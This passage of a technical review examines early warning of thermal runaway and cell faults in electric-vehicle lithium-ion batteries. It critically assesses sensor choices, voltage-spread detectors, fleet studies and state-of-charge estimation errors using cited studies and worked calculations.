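*XGBoost-Powered Predictive Analytics for Early Identification of Thermal Runaway in Lithium-Ion Batteries* (2026) applies the same kind of classifier to the last seconds before failure. The data come from 209 tests in which a machine pressed an indenter into a cell. A reading counted as critical if the temperature was above 80 °C or the voltage was below 3.0 V. The classifier was trained on 167 tests and evaluated on the other 42, where it predicted critical readings from voltage, force and the rates of change of temperature and voltage. Its F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, was 0.98. On average, it gave a warning 8.3 seconds before a cell crossed one of the two limits.

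The F1 score overstates how good the classifier is because it is calculated over data points rather than batteries. About 45% of the points in these tests are critical, compared with roughly 2% in normal use by the study's estimate. The classifier also had to predict only five readings ahead, less than a quarter of a second at the fastest sampling rate. Much of the score therefore comes from recognising cells that have already failed.

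The classifier completely missed 8 of 47 failures (17%) when counted by battery test. Only 42 tests were set aside for evaluation, so the 47 must include some that the classifier had trained on, and the miss rate on new batteries could be higher. The classifier also raised 0.4 false alarms per hour in periods without a critical event. At that rate, a car used for an hour a day would produce about 12 false alarms a month.

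Crush tests are repeatable and supply many recorded failures, which fleets rarely do. They are a reasonable substitute for a crash or for road debris that pierces the pack, but a poor one for a defect that grows during normal use.

Ullah, Zamir and Khan (2026), in *Regime-Aware Physics-Guided Early Warning of Lithium-Ion Battery Thermal Runaway*, ran 30 crush tests, 20 of which ended in runaway. Their network detected 92% of the runaways, with a mean lead time of 15.6 seconds. Without the force readings, the detection rate fell to 65% and the mean lead time to 6.2 seconds. The force sensor directly measures the cause of failure in a crush test, but a lithium dendrite growing through a separator gives no comparable signal. Ullah and colleagues say that force may also matter less in overcharging, external heating or ageing.

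The other reason is that the experimenter's choice of test determines how quickly a cell fails. Khan and colleagues found that runaway followed almost at once when a nail pierced a cell, but took longer when they compressed the cell. *Data-Driven Multi-Sensor Early Warning and Risk-Oriented Prognostics* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the slowest case, in which six NCM cells heated themselves in a calorimeter, a chamber that prevents heat from escaping. The cells took 15 to 25 hours to reach runaway. A warning rule based mainly on chamber heating and pressure triggered 59 to 157 minutes before runaway, and one based on voltage and internal resistance triggered 489 to 835 minutes before.

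Published lead times range from about 8 seconds to almost 14 hours, mostly because researchers made the cells fail in different ways. The calorimeter results are also hard to apply to cars. In a pack, some of the heat would escape, and a car has no equivalent of the chamber's heating power, which was one of the model's inputs.

### Gas, pressure and force sensors

Extra sensors can give earlier warning, but how much earlier depends on the failure. Torres-Castro and colleagues heated a single LFP cell and measured how much warning each method gave before the cell began warming faster than 6 °C per minute. Sensors for organic vapours gave 2.1 to 2.5 minutes. Impedance, the cell's resistance to alternating current, gave 16 minutes. The voltage dropped by only about 15 millivolts during the whole test. A hydrogen sensor never reacted, possibly because it needs at least 8,000 parts per million.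 When the researchers overcharged small packs instead, gas often appeared before any measurable change in impedance. They ran each setup only once, so the exact times are uncertain, but neither method worked well for both kinds of failure.

Each sensor also has its own ways of failing:

| Sensor | Advantage | Main problems in a car |
|---|---|---|
| Gas | Reacts soon after a cell vents | Exhaust fumes in a tunnel can set it off; vapours from adhesives dull it; gas may take minutes to reach a badly placed sensor |
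| Pressure | Small, and works almost anywhere in a sealed pack | The pulse is short, so it needs fast sampling; altitude and temperature also change the pressure |
| Force | Can react before the cell vents | Soft mats between cells can absorb the swelling |
| Impedance | Gave the longest warning in the heated LFP cell | Ageing connections look like a cell fault; a full measurement is impractical on board |

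Koch and colleagues report that gas sensors often cause false detections and that their heaters use a lot of power. In one of their three tests, the gas sensor gave an unusable signal, perhaps because thermal runaway had broken a wire.

The on-board review suggests using gas or pressure only to trigger faster voltage and temperature sampling, and shutting the battery down only once a second signal confirms the fault. This reduces false alarms but misses some real faults. If two sensors each detect 90% of runaways and their misses are independent, requiring both signals would detect only 81%. It would be safer to warn the occupants on one signal and wait for both before cutting the motor's power.

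A pressure sensor looks like the best value for recognising thermal runaway, because it is cheap, small and easy to place. But gas and pressure sensors in the pack react only after a cell has vented, so they can't detect a defective cell weeks earlier.

### How much time each response needs

| Response | Lead time needed | Could the tested methods provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop charging or limit the current | 1–3 seconds | Yes, in most crush tests |
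| Start extra cooling | 3–5 seconds | Usually, but cooling may not stop a severe short circuit |
| Leave the vehicle | About 5 minutes | Only if the failure is slow or the pack delays its spread |
| Move the vehicle away from people and buildings | Roughly 10 minutes with a driver present, hours if it is parked | Only in slow heating tests |
| Inspect the battery | Days or weeks | No |

The times for the first two responses come from the indentation study, and the five-minute figure for leaving the vehicle comes from the on-board review. The last two times are rough estimates because they depend on where the driver is and when a workshop is free.

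Stopping the charge is quick, but it can't always stop the failure. Opening the pack's switches disconnects the charger, but an internal short circuit still drains the energy already in the cell, and any cells connected in parallel also discharge into the short. Stopping the charge helps most when charging is the cause, as in an overcharge.

Occupants have until smoke or fire reaches the cabin to escape, which can be well after the first cell fails. Koch and colleagues observed that runaway in one cell is usually over within 20 seconds to a minute, but that it typically spreads for several minutes before the battery housing gives way. If a pack reliably contains the fire for more than five minutes, even a detector that reacts only once runaway has begun can warn people in time to get out, which is also the reasoning behind the legal warning times. Without that containment, a lead of 8 or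 16 seconds is far too short.

Moving the car is riskier because driving draws current from the faulty battery and keeps the driver directly above it. Once a cell has vented, the better instruction is to get out and stay away. Moving the car makes sense only if the warning comes well before venting, and forecasts are not yet precise enough to plan around. When Shi and colleagues estimated the time left before runaway, their average error ranged from 8 minutes to more than 8 hours, depending on the cell and when they made the estimate.

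None of these temperature, gas or force measurements gave nearly enough warning for an inspection. Cell voltage is more promising, because a hidden short circuit slowly drains its cell long before the cell gets hot.

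## Why is a spread in cell voltages hard to interpret?

A cell with a slow internal short circuit loses charge faster than its neighbours, so its voltage gradually falls below theirs. But the voltages of healthy cells also drift apart, often by just as much. A detector has to identify the cause of the spread with little information besides the voltages themselves.

### Measuring the spread

The simplest measure is the range, which is the highest cell voltage minus the lowest. The standard deviation describes how far the cells typically lie from their average. A third measure treats each cell separately and subtracts the median voltage of the pack:

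r_i = v_i − median(v_1, …, v_n)

Suppose 95 cells of a 96-cell pack are at 3.700 volts and one is at 3.690. The range is 10 millivolts, but it doesn't identify the odd cell or show whether that cell is high or low. The standard deviation is only about 1 millivolt, because the other 95 cells are all at the same voltage. Each cell's difference from the median is −10 millivolts for the odd cell and zero for the rest, so this measure is the most useful for finding a single bad cell.

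Engineers can also measure the spread in state of charge. *Early Detection of Rare Events* (Boberg and Segerlund, 2023), a master's thesis written at Volvo Cars, calculated the ranges of both cell voltage and state of charge for packs with 108 measuring points. The two ranges usually rose together, but in many readouts one was large and the other small. Some disagreement is expected because the slope of the open-circuit voltage curve varies with the state of charge.

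### Harmless and dangerous causes

| Cause | Typical pattern in the voltages | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven ageing | A cell with less capacity is among the highest at the end of a charge and the lowest at the end of a discharge | Usually low |
| Temperature differences | Colder cells have more resistance, so their voltage drops further under load | Usually low |
| Heavy load | Small differences in resistance become visible, then fade when the current stops | Low |
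| Measurement error | A constant offset, or a jump in a single reading | Low, unless it masks a fault |
| Poor connection | The gap grows with the current and almost disappears at rest | The connection can overheat |
| Abnormal self-discharge | The gap widens while the vehicle is parked | Can be an early sign of a short circuit |
| Internal short circuit | The cell's voltage keeps falling relative to the others, whatever the load | Can lead to thermal runaway |

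Healthy and faulty cells can produce voltage spreads that differ only in size. If the resistances of two healthy cells differ by 0.1 milliohm, their voltages differ by 10 millivolts at 100 amperes and are equal at rest. A poor connection that adds 1 milliohm produces the same pattern, ten times larger, and releases 10 watts of heat at that current. An engineer has to decide where between these two values a difference in resistance counts as a fault.

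The size of the voltage gap is a poor indicator of danger. Li and colleagues describe a vehicle in which one cell had an internal short circuit and another merely had an inconsistent voltage. Both cells stayed within the normal voltage limits and within 0.3 volts of the median, and for a while their deviations overlapped. A third cell deviated briefly and recovered, probably because of hard driving. Some cells that engineers first labelled as inconsistent later developed a short circuit.

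Most deviations caused by a cell defect seem to be "soft shorts", in which a cell discharges faster than it should. Boberg and Segerlund cite an estimate that soft shorts make up about 98% of cell deviations in electric cars. Low capacity and poor electrical isolation account for about 1% each, and sudden, severe short circuits are extremely rare.

Extra resistance may be a poor sign of a faulty cell. *Health feature extraction from battery energy storage system field fault data* (Wong, Weng and colleagues, 2026) studied 25 modules from a grid-storage battery. Each module had 14 groups of parallel cells, and an investigation after the failure had found one faulty group in each. Capacity and the rate of capacity loss differed statistically significantly between faulty and healthy groups, but internal resistance did not. Even for the two capacity measures, the values for faulty and healthy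 groups overlapped, so no single threshold would have separated them without errors.

### How balancing can hide a leaking cell

Balancing is meant to remove the spread in charge, whatever its cause. In a common design, the BMS connects a small load to the cells with the most charge and drains them until they match the rest.

If one cell has a slow short circuit, the BMS drains all the others to match it. The cell voltages stay together and the fault seems to disappear, although the cell is still leaking. The driver may notice only that a parked car loses a little more range than it used to. As long as the BMS can drain the healthy cells as fast as the faulty one leaks, the spread may never reach an alarm limit. Once the short circuit worsens and the faulty cell leaks faster than the BMS can drain the others, the spread appears, but by then the fault is more dangerous.

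The evidence is then in the balancing record, where one cell never needs draining and all the others do. A detector on a server may not receive that record. The data Li and colleagues used contain voltages, temperatures, current and charging status, but no balancing activity. A detector can also mistake a harmless difference in charge for a fault, since the difference can persist for weeks if the BMS rarely has time to balance the pack. *Periodic Segmentation Transformer-Based Internal Short Circuit Detection Method for Battery Packs* notes that methods based on inconsistency depend on a robust balancing scheme and tend to be insensitive to minor short circuits.

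### What a 100-ohm short circuit does to the voltage

A worked example shows how small the signal is. At 3.7 volts, a 100-ohm internal short circuit draws

I = 3.7 V / 100 Ω = 37 mA

Over 24 hours the cell loses about 0.89 ampere-hours, or 0.6% of the charge in a 150 ampere-hour cell. The resulting change in voltage depends on the slope of the open-circuit voltage curve. The NCM-type cells that Wong and colleagues studied operate between 3.0 and 4.2 volts, an average of 12 millivolts per percentage point of charge. For LFP, *LiFePO4 Battery SOC Estimation under OCV-SOC Curve Error* (2024) reports that an error of 1 millivolt on the plateau can shift the estimated charge by nearly 5 points, which implies a slope of about 0.2 millivolts per point. The racing kart's LFP pack had a steeper plateau of 0.7 to 1.8 millivolts per point.

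| Short circuit | Charge lost per day | NCM, 12 mV per point | LFP, 0.2 mV per point | LFP, 0.7–1.8 mV per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ohms | 0.06% | 0.7 mV | 0.01 mV | 0.04–0.1 mV |
| 100 ohms | 0.6% | 7 mV | 0.1 mV | 0.4–1.1 mV |
| 10 ohms | 6% | 71 mV | 1.2 mV | 4–11 mV |

The LFP figures are slightly too high because the table uses 3.7 volts throughout. *Comprehensive early warning strategies based on consistency deviation of thermal–electrical characteristics* lists a nominal voltage of 3.2 volts for an LFP cell, which would make the calculated leak about 14% smaller.

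The sensors in the modules that Wong and colleagues studied were precise to 1 millivolt. At that precision, one day of leakage through a 100-ohm short circuit would be visible in an average NCM cell, but on the flattest LFP plateau the reading would take more than a week to change by 1 millivolt. Accuracy is a further limit, because measurement error alone could explain 10 millivolts on Xu and Zhou's figures. The NCM cell would take about a day and a half to exceed that amount. The LFP cell would take between 9 and 24 days with the kart's slopes, and on the flattest plateau it would lose half its charge before exceeding it.

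A voltage spread is easier to interpret when a detector follows the same cell over time. The detector can compare the cell's deviation from the median voltage today with its deviation last week, which cancels out any constant sensor offset. But this works only if the pack had rested for a similar time at a similar charge and temperature before both measurements, and if no balancing took place between them.

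For LFP, differences between cells are easiest to see near the ends of the voltage curve. *Bias-Compensated State of Charge and State of Health Joint Estimation* (2024) puts the flat zone between 10% and 95% charge, so a leaking cell shows up most clearly when the driver charges the car almost to full or runs it nearly empty. Near empty, the leaking cell reaches the steep part of the curve before the others, and *Internal short circuit detection in Li-ion batteries using supervised machine learning* uses this effect as a signal. If the owner keeps the car between 20% and 80% charge, a detector may get very little useful data. The flat curve also limits diagnosis in stationary batteries. *Degradation mode estimation using reconstructed open circuit voltage curves* (2024) applied one method to home storage systems of both chemistries and did not reach high certainty for LFP.

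Laboratory tests can make the problem look much easier than it is. In *Comparison among Machine Learning Models Applied in Lithium-ion Battery Internal Short Circuit*, Zhang, Arrinda and Perez trained classifiers on simulated short circuits of between 5 and 1,000 ohms. The best one was about 90% accurate when tested on a real cell with a 10-ohm resistor connected across it. But that cell held only 3.7 ampere-hours, so the resistor would have emptied it in about ten hours. The same resistor would take about 40 times as long to empty a 150 ampere-hour cell.

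### DeFault: diagnosis from 500 seconds of voltage

DeFault, a detector developed by Li and colleagues, is designed to recognise the type of fault from a short stretch of data around the end of a charge, when the current changes abruptly and the cells begin to settle. It needs no history of the vehicle, and every vehicle produces such data regularly.

The 99 vehicles provided 47,968 labelled samples. Each pack had 14 nickel-based (NCM) cells in series, which give only about 52 volts, while a typical electric car runs at several hundred. The BMS manufacturer kept the vehicles' use confidential, so it is unclear how similar they are to passenger cars.

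Engineers had assigned the labels after recalls, complaints and accidents:

- **Excessive inconsistency:** the BMS kept reporting an imbalance, and a cell stayed apart from the others without leaking continuously.
- **Abnormal self-discharge:** customers complained of lost range after parking, and the cell's voltage fell too fast at rest.
- **Abnormal capacity loss:** the cell reached the upper voltage limit first during charging and the lower limit first afterwards.
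- **Internal short circuit:** the cell's voltage fell steadily whatever the load, and an investigation traced this to a failed separator or a dendrite.

DeFault processes each cell as follows:

1. It takes 500 seconds of readings, which is 50 values at ten-second spacing, and subtracts the pack's median voltage from each.
2. It scales the resulting sequence to run from −1 to 1.
3. It converts the scaled sequence into three square images, in which the pixel in row i and column j compares the readings at times i and j.
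4. One neural network processes the images and another processes the unscaled sequence. A "cross-attention" step then lets each network's output determine which parts of the other's output get the most weight.
5. A classifier gives a probability for each of the four faults and for "fault-free".

The three images compare the readings in different ways. In the Gramian angular field, each pixel is cos(arccos r_i + arccos r_j), where r_i and r_j are the scaled readings. It equals 1 if both readings are at the maximum and −1 if one is at the maximum and the other at the minimum. The Markov transition field sorts the readings into bins, and each pixel gives the probability of moving from the bin at time i to the bin at time j. The recurrence plot is black and white and marks the pairs of moments around which the sequence behaved similarly.

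The scaling in step 2 removes the size of the deviation, so the images show only its shape. A harmless 3-millivolt wobble and a dangerous 300-millivolt drop could produce the same image. The detector therefore also needs the original sequence. It did better with both inputs than with either alone, and its average F1 score was 6.3% higher than with the best simpler way of combining them.

With 500-second snapshots, DeFault reached an average accuracy of 0.96 and an F1 score of 0.84. Extending the snapshots to 1,000 seconds raised accuracy by only 0.73% and made training almost five times slower. Even with the shortest snapshots, 100 seconds long, DeFault identified more than 96% of the internal-short samples. Li and colleagues kept all the samples from each vehicle in either the training or the test data, so the detector could not score well just by recognising a vehicle.

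The result for short circuits is encouraging, but it probably doesn't mean that DeFault can detect a slow leak as it happens. A 100-ohm short circuit would lower the voltage of the 150 ampere-hour NCM cell in the example by about 0.04 millivolts in 500 seconds. DeFault must be detecting either more severe short circuits or the deviation that a leak has built up over days, which balancing can erase.

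The engineers based the labels partly on voltage patterns and took only some of the packs apart, so DeFault may have learned to reproduce their rules of thumb, including any mistakes. Automating slow expert work would still be useful, but agreement with the engineers' labels is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement with defects found by dismantling every pack.

DeFault did worse at the simpler task of separating faulty samples from healthy ones. Its accuracy was 0.94 to 0.97, but its F1 score was only 0.69 to 0.80. An F1 score of 0.80 could mean that a fifth of the alarms are false and the detector misses a fifth of the faulty samples. This result is more relevant to an operator deciding which vehicles to call in.

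Li and colleagues did not validate DeFault on LFP batteries. They suggest transferring what the network has learned from nickel-based packs, but the fault patterns may be too faint in LFP cells for this to work. On the flat part of an LFP cell's voltage curve, the loss of charge that caused their 3-millivolt fault signal could produce a deviation well below the sensor's precision.

### Allowing for the way a car is driven

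Restricting the data to the end of a charge avoids most of the disturbance from driving. The alternative is to predict how much spread the driving should cause. *Fusing Driving Behavior Features for Detecting Early Voltage Consistency Anomaly* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with data from 20 electric taxis of the same model, recorded in Wuhan for up to ten months. The method divides each trip into segments according to whether the driver was pressing the accelerator, was pressing the brake or had just released either pedal. For each kind of segment, a small neural network predicts the normal spread from the speed, current, state of charge and outside temperature, along with acceleration or pedal position. The detector raises an alarm if the measured spread is too far above the prediction.

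The researchers trained the networks on four taxis with few problems and checked them on four more. Normal behavior varied even among identical taxis. For one kind of segment, the average relative error was 18% to 29% in three of the taxis used for checking but 69% in the fourth.

On the remaining 12 taxis, the mean recall was 0.87, ranging from 0.64 to 1.00. Across all 12, there were 445 correct alarms, 67 missed faults and 7,007 false alarms, so only 6% of the alarms were correct. False alarms occurred in 0.7% of the normal segments, but a taxi drives so many segments that this comes to about three false alarms per vehicle per day of driving.

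Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that many of these alarms may be early signs of faults that had no time to develop during the study. That is possible, but nobody inspected the batteries to check. The study also defined a fault as any segment in which the voltage range exceeded 0.1 volts, which a fixed threshold can detect by itself. The recall of 0.87 therefore measures how well the detector agrees with that simple rule. The evidence for early detection is a few examples in which an alarm came shortly before the range crossed the limit. Modelling the driver's behaviour is a sensible way to remove one harmless cause of spread, but the results don't show that it finds dangerous cells.

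### Large spreads in 20,000 Volvos

Boberg and Segerlund studied a much larger fleet, with about five million readouts from roughly 20,000 cars. Each car sent a readout every day and a half on average. About 400 of the cars (2%) had a spread of at least 9 percentage points in state of charge at some point. After removing data errors and brief deviations, and asking a Volvo battery expert about the doubtful cases, they labelled only 26 cars as failed. So only about one in 16 cars with a very large spread seemed to have a failing battery. They had no repair records to confirm this, and some of the 26 cases were uncertain.

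The best neural network used the largest deviations in voltage and state of charge over ten successive readouts. On the test cars, it found 4 of the 5 failing batteries and passed 96.3% of the healthy ones. The test included about 4,170 healthy cars, so the network raised around 150 false alarms, or almost 40 for every failing battery it found. A simpler rule based on a rolling median found 3 of the 5 and raised 543 false alarms. It worked well when a cell drifted slowly but tended to miss sudden changes.

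For the four batteries it detected, the network raised its first alarm 299, 34, 5 and 2 days before the spread reached 9 points. The first two lead times would leave plenty of time for a workshop visit, but the last two might not. Boberg and Segerlund chose the 9-point threshold themselves, and the spread may reach it well before or after the driver notices a problem.

A stricter network would produce far fewer false alarms. On the cars used to tune the models, some versions wrongly flagged only about 0.1% of healthy cars, but they found just three or four of the six failing batteries. Boberg and Segerlund put more weight on finding every failure and concluded that the results were "not good enough" for real use. They expected better labels to help more than a more advanced network, which seems right because so much of the work went into deciding which cars had failed.

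### What were the 128,000 devices?

*Realistic multi-fault diagnostics of millions-scale Li-ion batteries with rapid unsupervised learning* (Xie, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this kind. The method screens for abnormal devices using the envelope of the cell voltages, groups similar cells to find the faulty ones, then applies rules to identify the type of fault. It needs no labelled faults for training. On data from more than 128,000 devices, its accuracy was 97.33% for devices and 99.66% for cells.

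The devices may not have been cars. Xie and colleagues developed the method for battery-swapping stations, where drivers exchange an empty battery for a charged one, and these stations can serve scooters and trucks as well as cars. The researchers also present the results as relevant to large-scale energy storage. The test is good evidence that the method can handle sparse data from a very large fleet, but it should not count as a trial on 128,000 electric cars.

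The accuracy figures are also weaker evidence than they seem. If the 97.33% applies to the whole fleet, the method misjudged about 3,400 devices, and the figure doesn't show how many of those errors were missed faults. Laboratory tests on recalled batteries did confirm low-capacity cells and very small short circuits, which is stronger evidence than agreement with a voltage rule. Other groups can't easily repeat the full test, because *Code for : Realistic Multi-Fault Diagnostics of Millions-Scale Li-ion batteries* (2026) includes only part of the raw data.

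## Why are state-of-charge faults hard to tell from estimation errors?

State of charge (SOC) reflects the average lithium concentration in the particles of the negative electrode. No sensor in a production car can measure that concentration, so the battery management system (BMS) has to estimate SOC. When the displayed charge suddenly drops, the battery may have a fault or the estimate may be wrong.

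*Smart sensing breaks the accuracy barrier in battery state monitoring* (Bian, Zou and colleagues, 2025) puts the maximum error of state-of-charge estimators in practical use at 3% to 5%. Research papers report average errors of 0.4% to 1.1%. Part of that gap comes from comparing a maximum with an average, but the paper also says that manufacturers rarely adopt the advanced methods, because they are hard to apply outside the laboratory.

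### How the estimates go wrong

Current counting also adds up the errors of the current sensor. Suppose the sensor reads the discharge current 0.5 amperes too low. After ten hours of driving, the BMS has missed

0.5 A × 10 h = 5 Ah

which is 3.3% of the charge in a 150 ampere-hour pack. The display now shows 3.3 percentage points too much. At this rate, counting alone would reach the 3% to 5% range after 9 to 15 hours.

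If the BMS assumes the wrong capacity, its state-of-charge error grows as the pack discharges. For example, if the pack has aged to 120 ampere-hours but the BMS still assumes 150, then after a full charge and 60 ampere-hours of driving the display shows 60% when the true figure is 50%. After 120 ampere-hours, it shows 20% although the pack is empty.

The usual correction is to look up the charge from the resting voltage. Wong and colleagues derive how a voltage error carries over into the result:

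SOC error ≈ ε / S

where ε is the error in the voltage and S is the slope of the open-circuit voltage curve. With a 5-millivolt error, the SOC is off by about 0.4 points on the average NCM-type slope and by 3 to 7 points on the racing kart's LFP plateau. A car in daily use may also seldom rest long enough for the voltage to settle.

A Kalman filter combines the two methods, weighting each by how uncertain it is. In the version that Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *An adaptive estimation approach based on fisher information*, use for LFP cells, the update is

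SOC_est = SOC_count + K · (SOC_volt − SOC_count)

K = P / (P + R)

The filter's gain is K = P/(P + R), where P is the variance of the counted SOC and R is the variance of the SOC derived from voltage. Suppose counting gives 52%, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the voltage gives 48%. If the voltage-based figure has a standard deviation of 0.4 points, as it might for NCM, K is 0.86 and the filter's estimate is 48.6%. If the standard deviation is 7 points, as it might be for LFP, K is 0.02 and the estimate stays at 51.9%. So on the LFP voltage plateau the filter relies almost entirely on current counting, and the error from a current-sensor offset can keep building up.

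Shi, Jiang and colleagues measured state-of-charge estimation error on a small LFP cell in the laboratory. They compared their method with an unscented Kalman filter, a common version of the Kalman filter for nonlinear systems. The unscented filter's root-mean-square error was 3.9 percentage points under good conditions and 6.7 points when they kept the cell between 20% and 80% charge for about 24 hours. They had deliberately started the filter with an estimate 80 points too high, and it took 2.7 hours to bring the error below 10 points.

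They then made the test harder by adding a current offset or by cooling the cell:

| Estimator | Error with a current offset | Error at 10 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Unscented Kalman filter | 15.4 points | 28.1 points |
| LSTM network | 8.2 points | 11.4 points |
| Transformer network | 9.6 points | 10.0 points |
| Shi, Jiang and colleagues' method | 3.0 points | 3.3 points |

Both tests were harsher than normal use. The current offset was only 0.05 amperes, but the cell held 1.2 ampere-hours, so an estimate based on counting charge alone would have drifted by the cell's entire capacity in 24 hours. In the cold test, the unscented filter used settings measured at 25 °C, whereas a carmaker would normally store settings for several temperatures. Still, Shi, Jiang and colleagues say that current offset is "almost always ignored in the literature", which suggests that many published error figures are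 too low.

The paper's own method continually re-estimates the cell's open-circuit voltage and gives that estimate less weight where the voltage curve is flat or the current hardly varies. But it assumes a known capacity and a voltage sensor with no constant offset, and neither is certain in an old car.

Learned estimators, such as the two networks in the table, are trained to predict SOC from recent voltage, current and temperature. They can be very accurate on data like their training data. An LSTM that Bian and colleagues trained on current and voltage had an average error of 0.17%, with regular recalibration in the laboratory. In a car, recalibration is expensive and usually requires a service centre, and the battery ages between recalibrations. Fleet data don't solve the problem, because a network trained on the BMS's own SOC estimates would learn to reproduce their errors.

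### Four causes of a low or jumping charge

| Cause | What the driver may notice | Reading that helps to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| The battery is nearly empty | The displayed charge is low and has fallen steadily | After a rest, all the cells have similarly low voltages |
| The estimate is wrong | The charge jumps, or drops while the car is parked | The rested cell voltages don't match the displayed charge |
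| The pack has lost capacity | The charge falls faster than it used to on the same trips | Fewer ampere-hours flow between two known levels of charge |
| One cell is weak | The car loses power with charge apparently left | One cell reaches its lower voltage limit while the others are well above theirs |

These causes can overlap. *VBFDD-Agent for Electric Vehicle Battery Fault Detection and Diagnosis* describes a parked car with almost no charge and a spread of 84 millivolts between its highest and lowest cells. On the average slope of an NCM-type voltage curve, that spread would mean a difference of 6 percentage points of charge, but it would mean less near empty, where the curve is steeper. The car may just have been nearly empty and slightly out of balance, or it may have had a failing cell. The system sensibly advised charging the car above 20% to see whether the spread persisted. Charging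 it fully would reveal more, because a cell that had lost capacity would overtake the others, while one that had only started with less charge would not.

To check for lost capacity across the whole pack, an engineer can divide the charge that has left the battery by the change in SOC between two rests:

capacity = charge delivered / (SOC_start − SOC_end)

If discharging 45 ampere-hours takes an NCM pack from 80% to 50% charge, its capacity is 150 ampere-hours. With an error of 0.4 percentage points at each end, the result could be anywhere from 146 to 154, which is good enough to spot a worn pack. For an LFP pack with errors of 7 points, it could be anywhere from about 100 to 280, which is too wide a range to show whether the pack is worn. An engineer would need readings near full and near empty, since Shi, Jiang and colleagues found that their cell's curve was steepest below about 9% and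 above about 98%.

Cold raises the cells' resistance, so a weak cell reaches its lower voltage limit sooner under load, and a cell that looks weak in cold weather may pass a test when it is warmer. Cold can also make the charge estimate less accurate. In *SoC Drop After Cold Parking at Low SoC* (2026), Volvo Car USA tells workshops that the displayed charge in certain models may fall by about 10–15% after parking at 10 °C or below with less than 40% charge. The higher figure shown before the drop is correct. Volvo tells technicians not to look for a fault or replace any parts, and planned software fixes for 2026.

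On the SOC display alone, this error looks like severe self-discharge. A 10-ohm internal short circuit would drain only about 6% of a 150 ampere-hour cell in a day. Cell voltages could distinguish the error from real self-discharge, because a calculation error doesn't change them.

But treating every jump in SOC as a software problem would be dangerous. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V700* (2025), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, covers 25,704 Nissan LEAFs, of which Nissan estimates that 1% have the defect. Lithium deposits in their cells can raise the resistance and may make the SOC fluctuate. The battery can then heat rapidly and catch fire during fast charging. Nissan's interim software prevents the car from recharging or restarting if it detects the fluctuation. Carmakers' instructions for a jumping SOC therefore differ, with one saying to leave the battery alone and another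 to stop charging.

### What a wrong charge reading can lead to

The most common danger is probably a sudden loss of drive power. In 2017, some early owners of the Chevrolet Bolt EV lost power sooner than the display had led them to expect. General Motors (GM), the car's maker, said in a statement published by Green Car Reports that a low battery voltage could make the car misreport its remaining range. GM's *Loss of Propulsion High Voltage Battery Without Notification* (2018) explains that the software in certain cars did not detect differences in charge between groups of cells. A weak group could therefore reach its lower limit without enough warning. Dealers reprogrammed a control module to provide more warning.

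A healthy pack can fail in the same way if the software stops managing it. The recall alert *2013 Chevrolet Volt* on Cars.com covers about 3,200 plug-in hybrids in which a software update may have disabled cell balancing, which could cause a loss of power. *BMW TSB #B612016*, a service bulletin for the 2019 BMW i3, lists high-voltage shutdowns below 8% charge and an excessively high displayed range. Even the low-charge warning that regulators require can come too late if the estimated SOC is too high.

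Another hazard is draining a cell too far and then charging it. *Fault Detection of Li–Ion Batteries in Electric Vehicles* describes how this can dissolve copper from the negative electrode's current collector, the metal foil that carries its current. The cell loses capacity and may develop an internal short circuit when it is recharged. If the SOC estimate is too low, the BMS may instead keep charging a full battery. Overcharging deposits metallic lithium on the negative electrode, which can also cause an internal short circuit.

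An SOC error alone should not cause either kind of damage, because the BMS also enforces voltage limits on the cells. Carmakers also leave a margin, and Bian and colleagues say that limited SOC accuracy restricts the usable range to 90–94% of the battery's charge. A faulty voltage sensor is worse. *A Sensor-Fault-Estimation Method for Lithium-Ion Batteries in Electric Vehicles* names it as a possible cause of both overcharge and over-discharge. A sensor that reads 50 millivolts too low lets the cell charge 50 millivolts past its limit. Near the end of the charge, the same reading may also lower the SOC estimate, so that both safeguards fail together.

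### When a detector relies on the charge estimate

Many detectors take SOC as an input, which creates a circular dependency. Zhang and colleagues' DyAD detector, for example, predicts a battery's voltage partly from its SOC. Suppose the BMS overestimates the charge of a healthy NCM pack by 5 percentage points. If voltage rises by 14 millivolts per point, a detector that has learned the voltage curve would expect 70 millivolts more than the real voltage. That gap is more than 20 times the 3-millivolt deviation in the developing fault that Li and colleagues followed, so it could easily cause a false alarm.

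For LFP, the same 5-point SOC error changes the expected voltage by only 4 to 9 millivolts on the plateau of the kart battery's voltage curve. But SOC errors tend to be larger in LFP packs, and near full or empty even a small error can put the predicted voltage on the wrong part of the curve.

An SOC error can also hide a fault. If a leaking cell lowers the pack's voltage and the BMS lowers its SOC estimate in response, the detector receives a low SOC and a low voltage, which are consistent with each other. The method of Li, Zhang and colleagues has a similar weakness, because it uses SOC to predict how much the cell voltages should differ. Cell voltages normally differ more when the battery is nearly empty, so an SOC estimate that is far too low could cause the method to classify an abnormal spread as normal.

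Better estimators don't necessarily remove this problem. *Residual Bias Compensation Dual Extended Kalman Filter for Physics-Based SOC Estimation* (Guo, Couto and colleagues, 2025) describes an estimator with a second filter that learns the persistent gap between an LFP cell's predicted and measured voltage and corrects for it. The average SOC error fell from 3.75% to 0.20%. But a fault can also cause a persistent gap, and the second filter may correct for that too, hiding the fault. A detector used with such an estimator should therefore monitor the size of the correction as well as the remaining error.

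A detector trained on cars whose SOC estimate is wrong in the cold may learn that error as normal behaviour. When the carmaker corrects the estimate in a software update, the detector could start to classify healthy cars as abnormal.

One safeguard is to leave SOC out of fault detection, as DeFault does by comparing each cell's voltage with the pack's median. Developers who need SOC can at least test how much errors in it affect the alarms. They can do this with existing data by shifting the recorded SOC values up and down by 5 percentage points and counting how many alarms appear or disappear.

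### Evidence from cars in service

The largest vehicle study aimed directly at this kind of fault is *Cloud-Based Fault Diagnosis of Lithium-Ion Battery Packs by Identifying SOC Abnormal Fluctuations* (2026), which uses data from 500 vehicles. Its algorithm estimates and predicts SOC with neural networks and filters, then treats fluctuations that differ from the prediction as signs of abnormal discharge. The largest such fluctuation in abnormal samples was more than four times the largest in normal samples. For some abnormal samples, the algorithm gave a warning over 12 hours before the fault was triggered.

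The results are promising, but comparing the largest fluctuations doesn't show how well typical faulty cars can be told apart from healthy ones, and the 12 hours applies only to some samples. Twelve hours would be enough time to tell a driver not to charge overnight, but often not enough to arrange a workshop visit.

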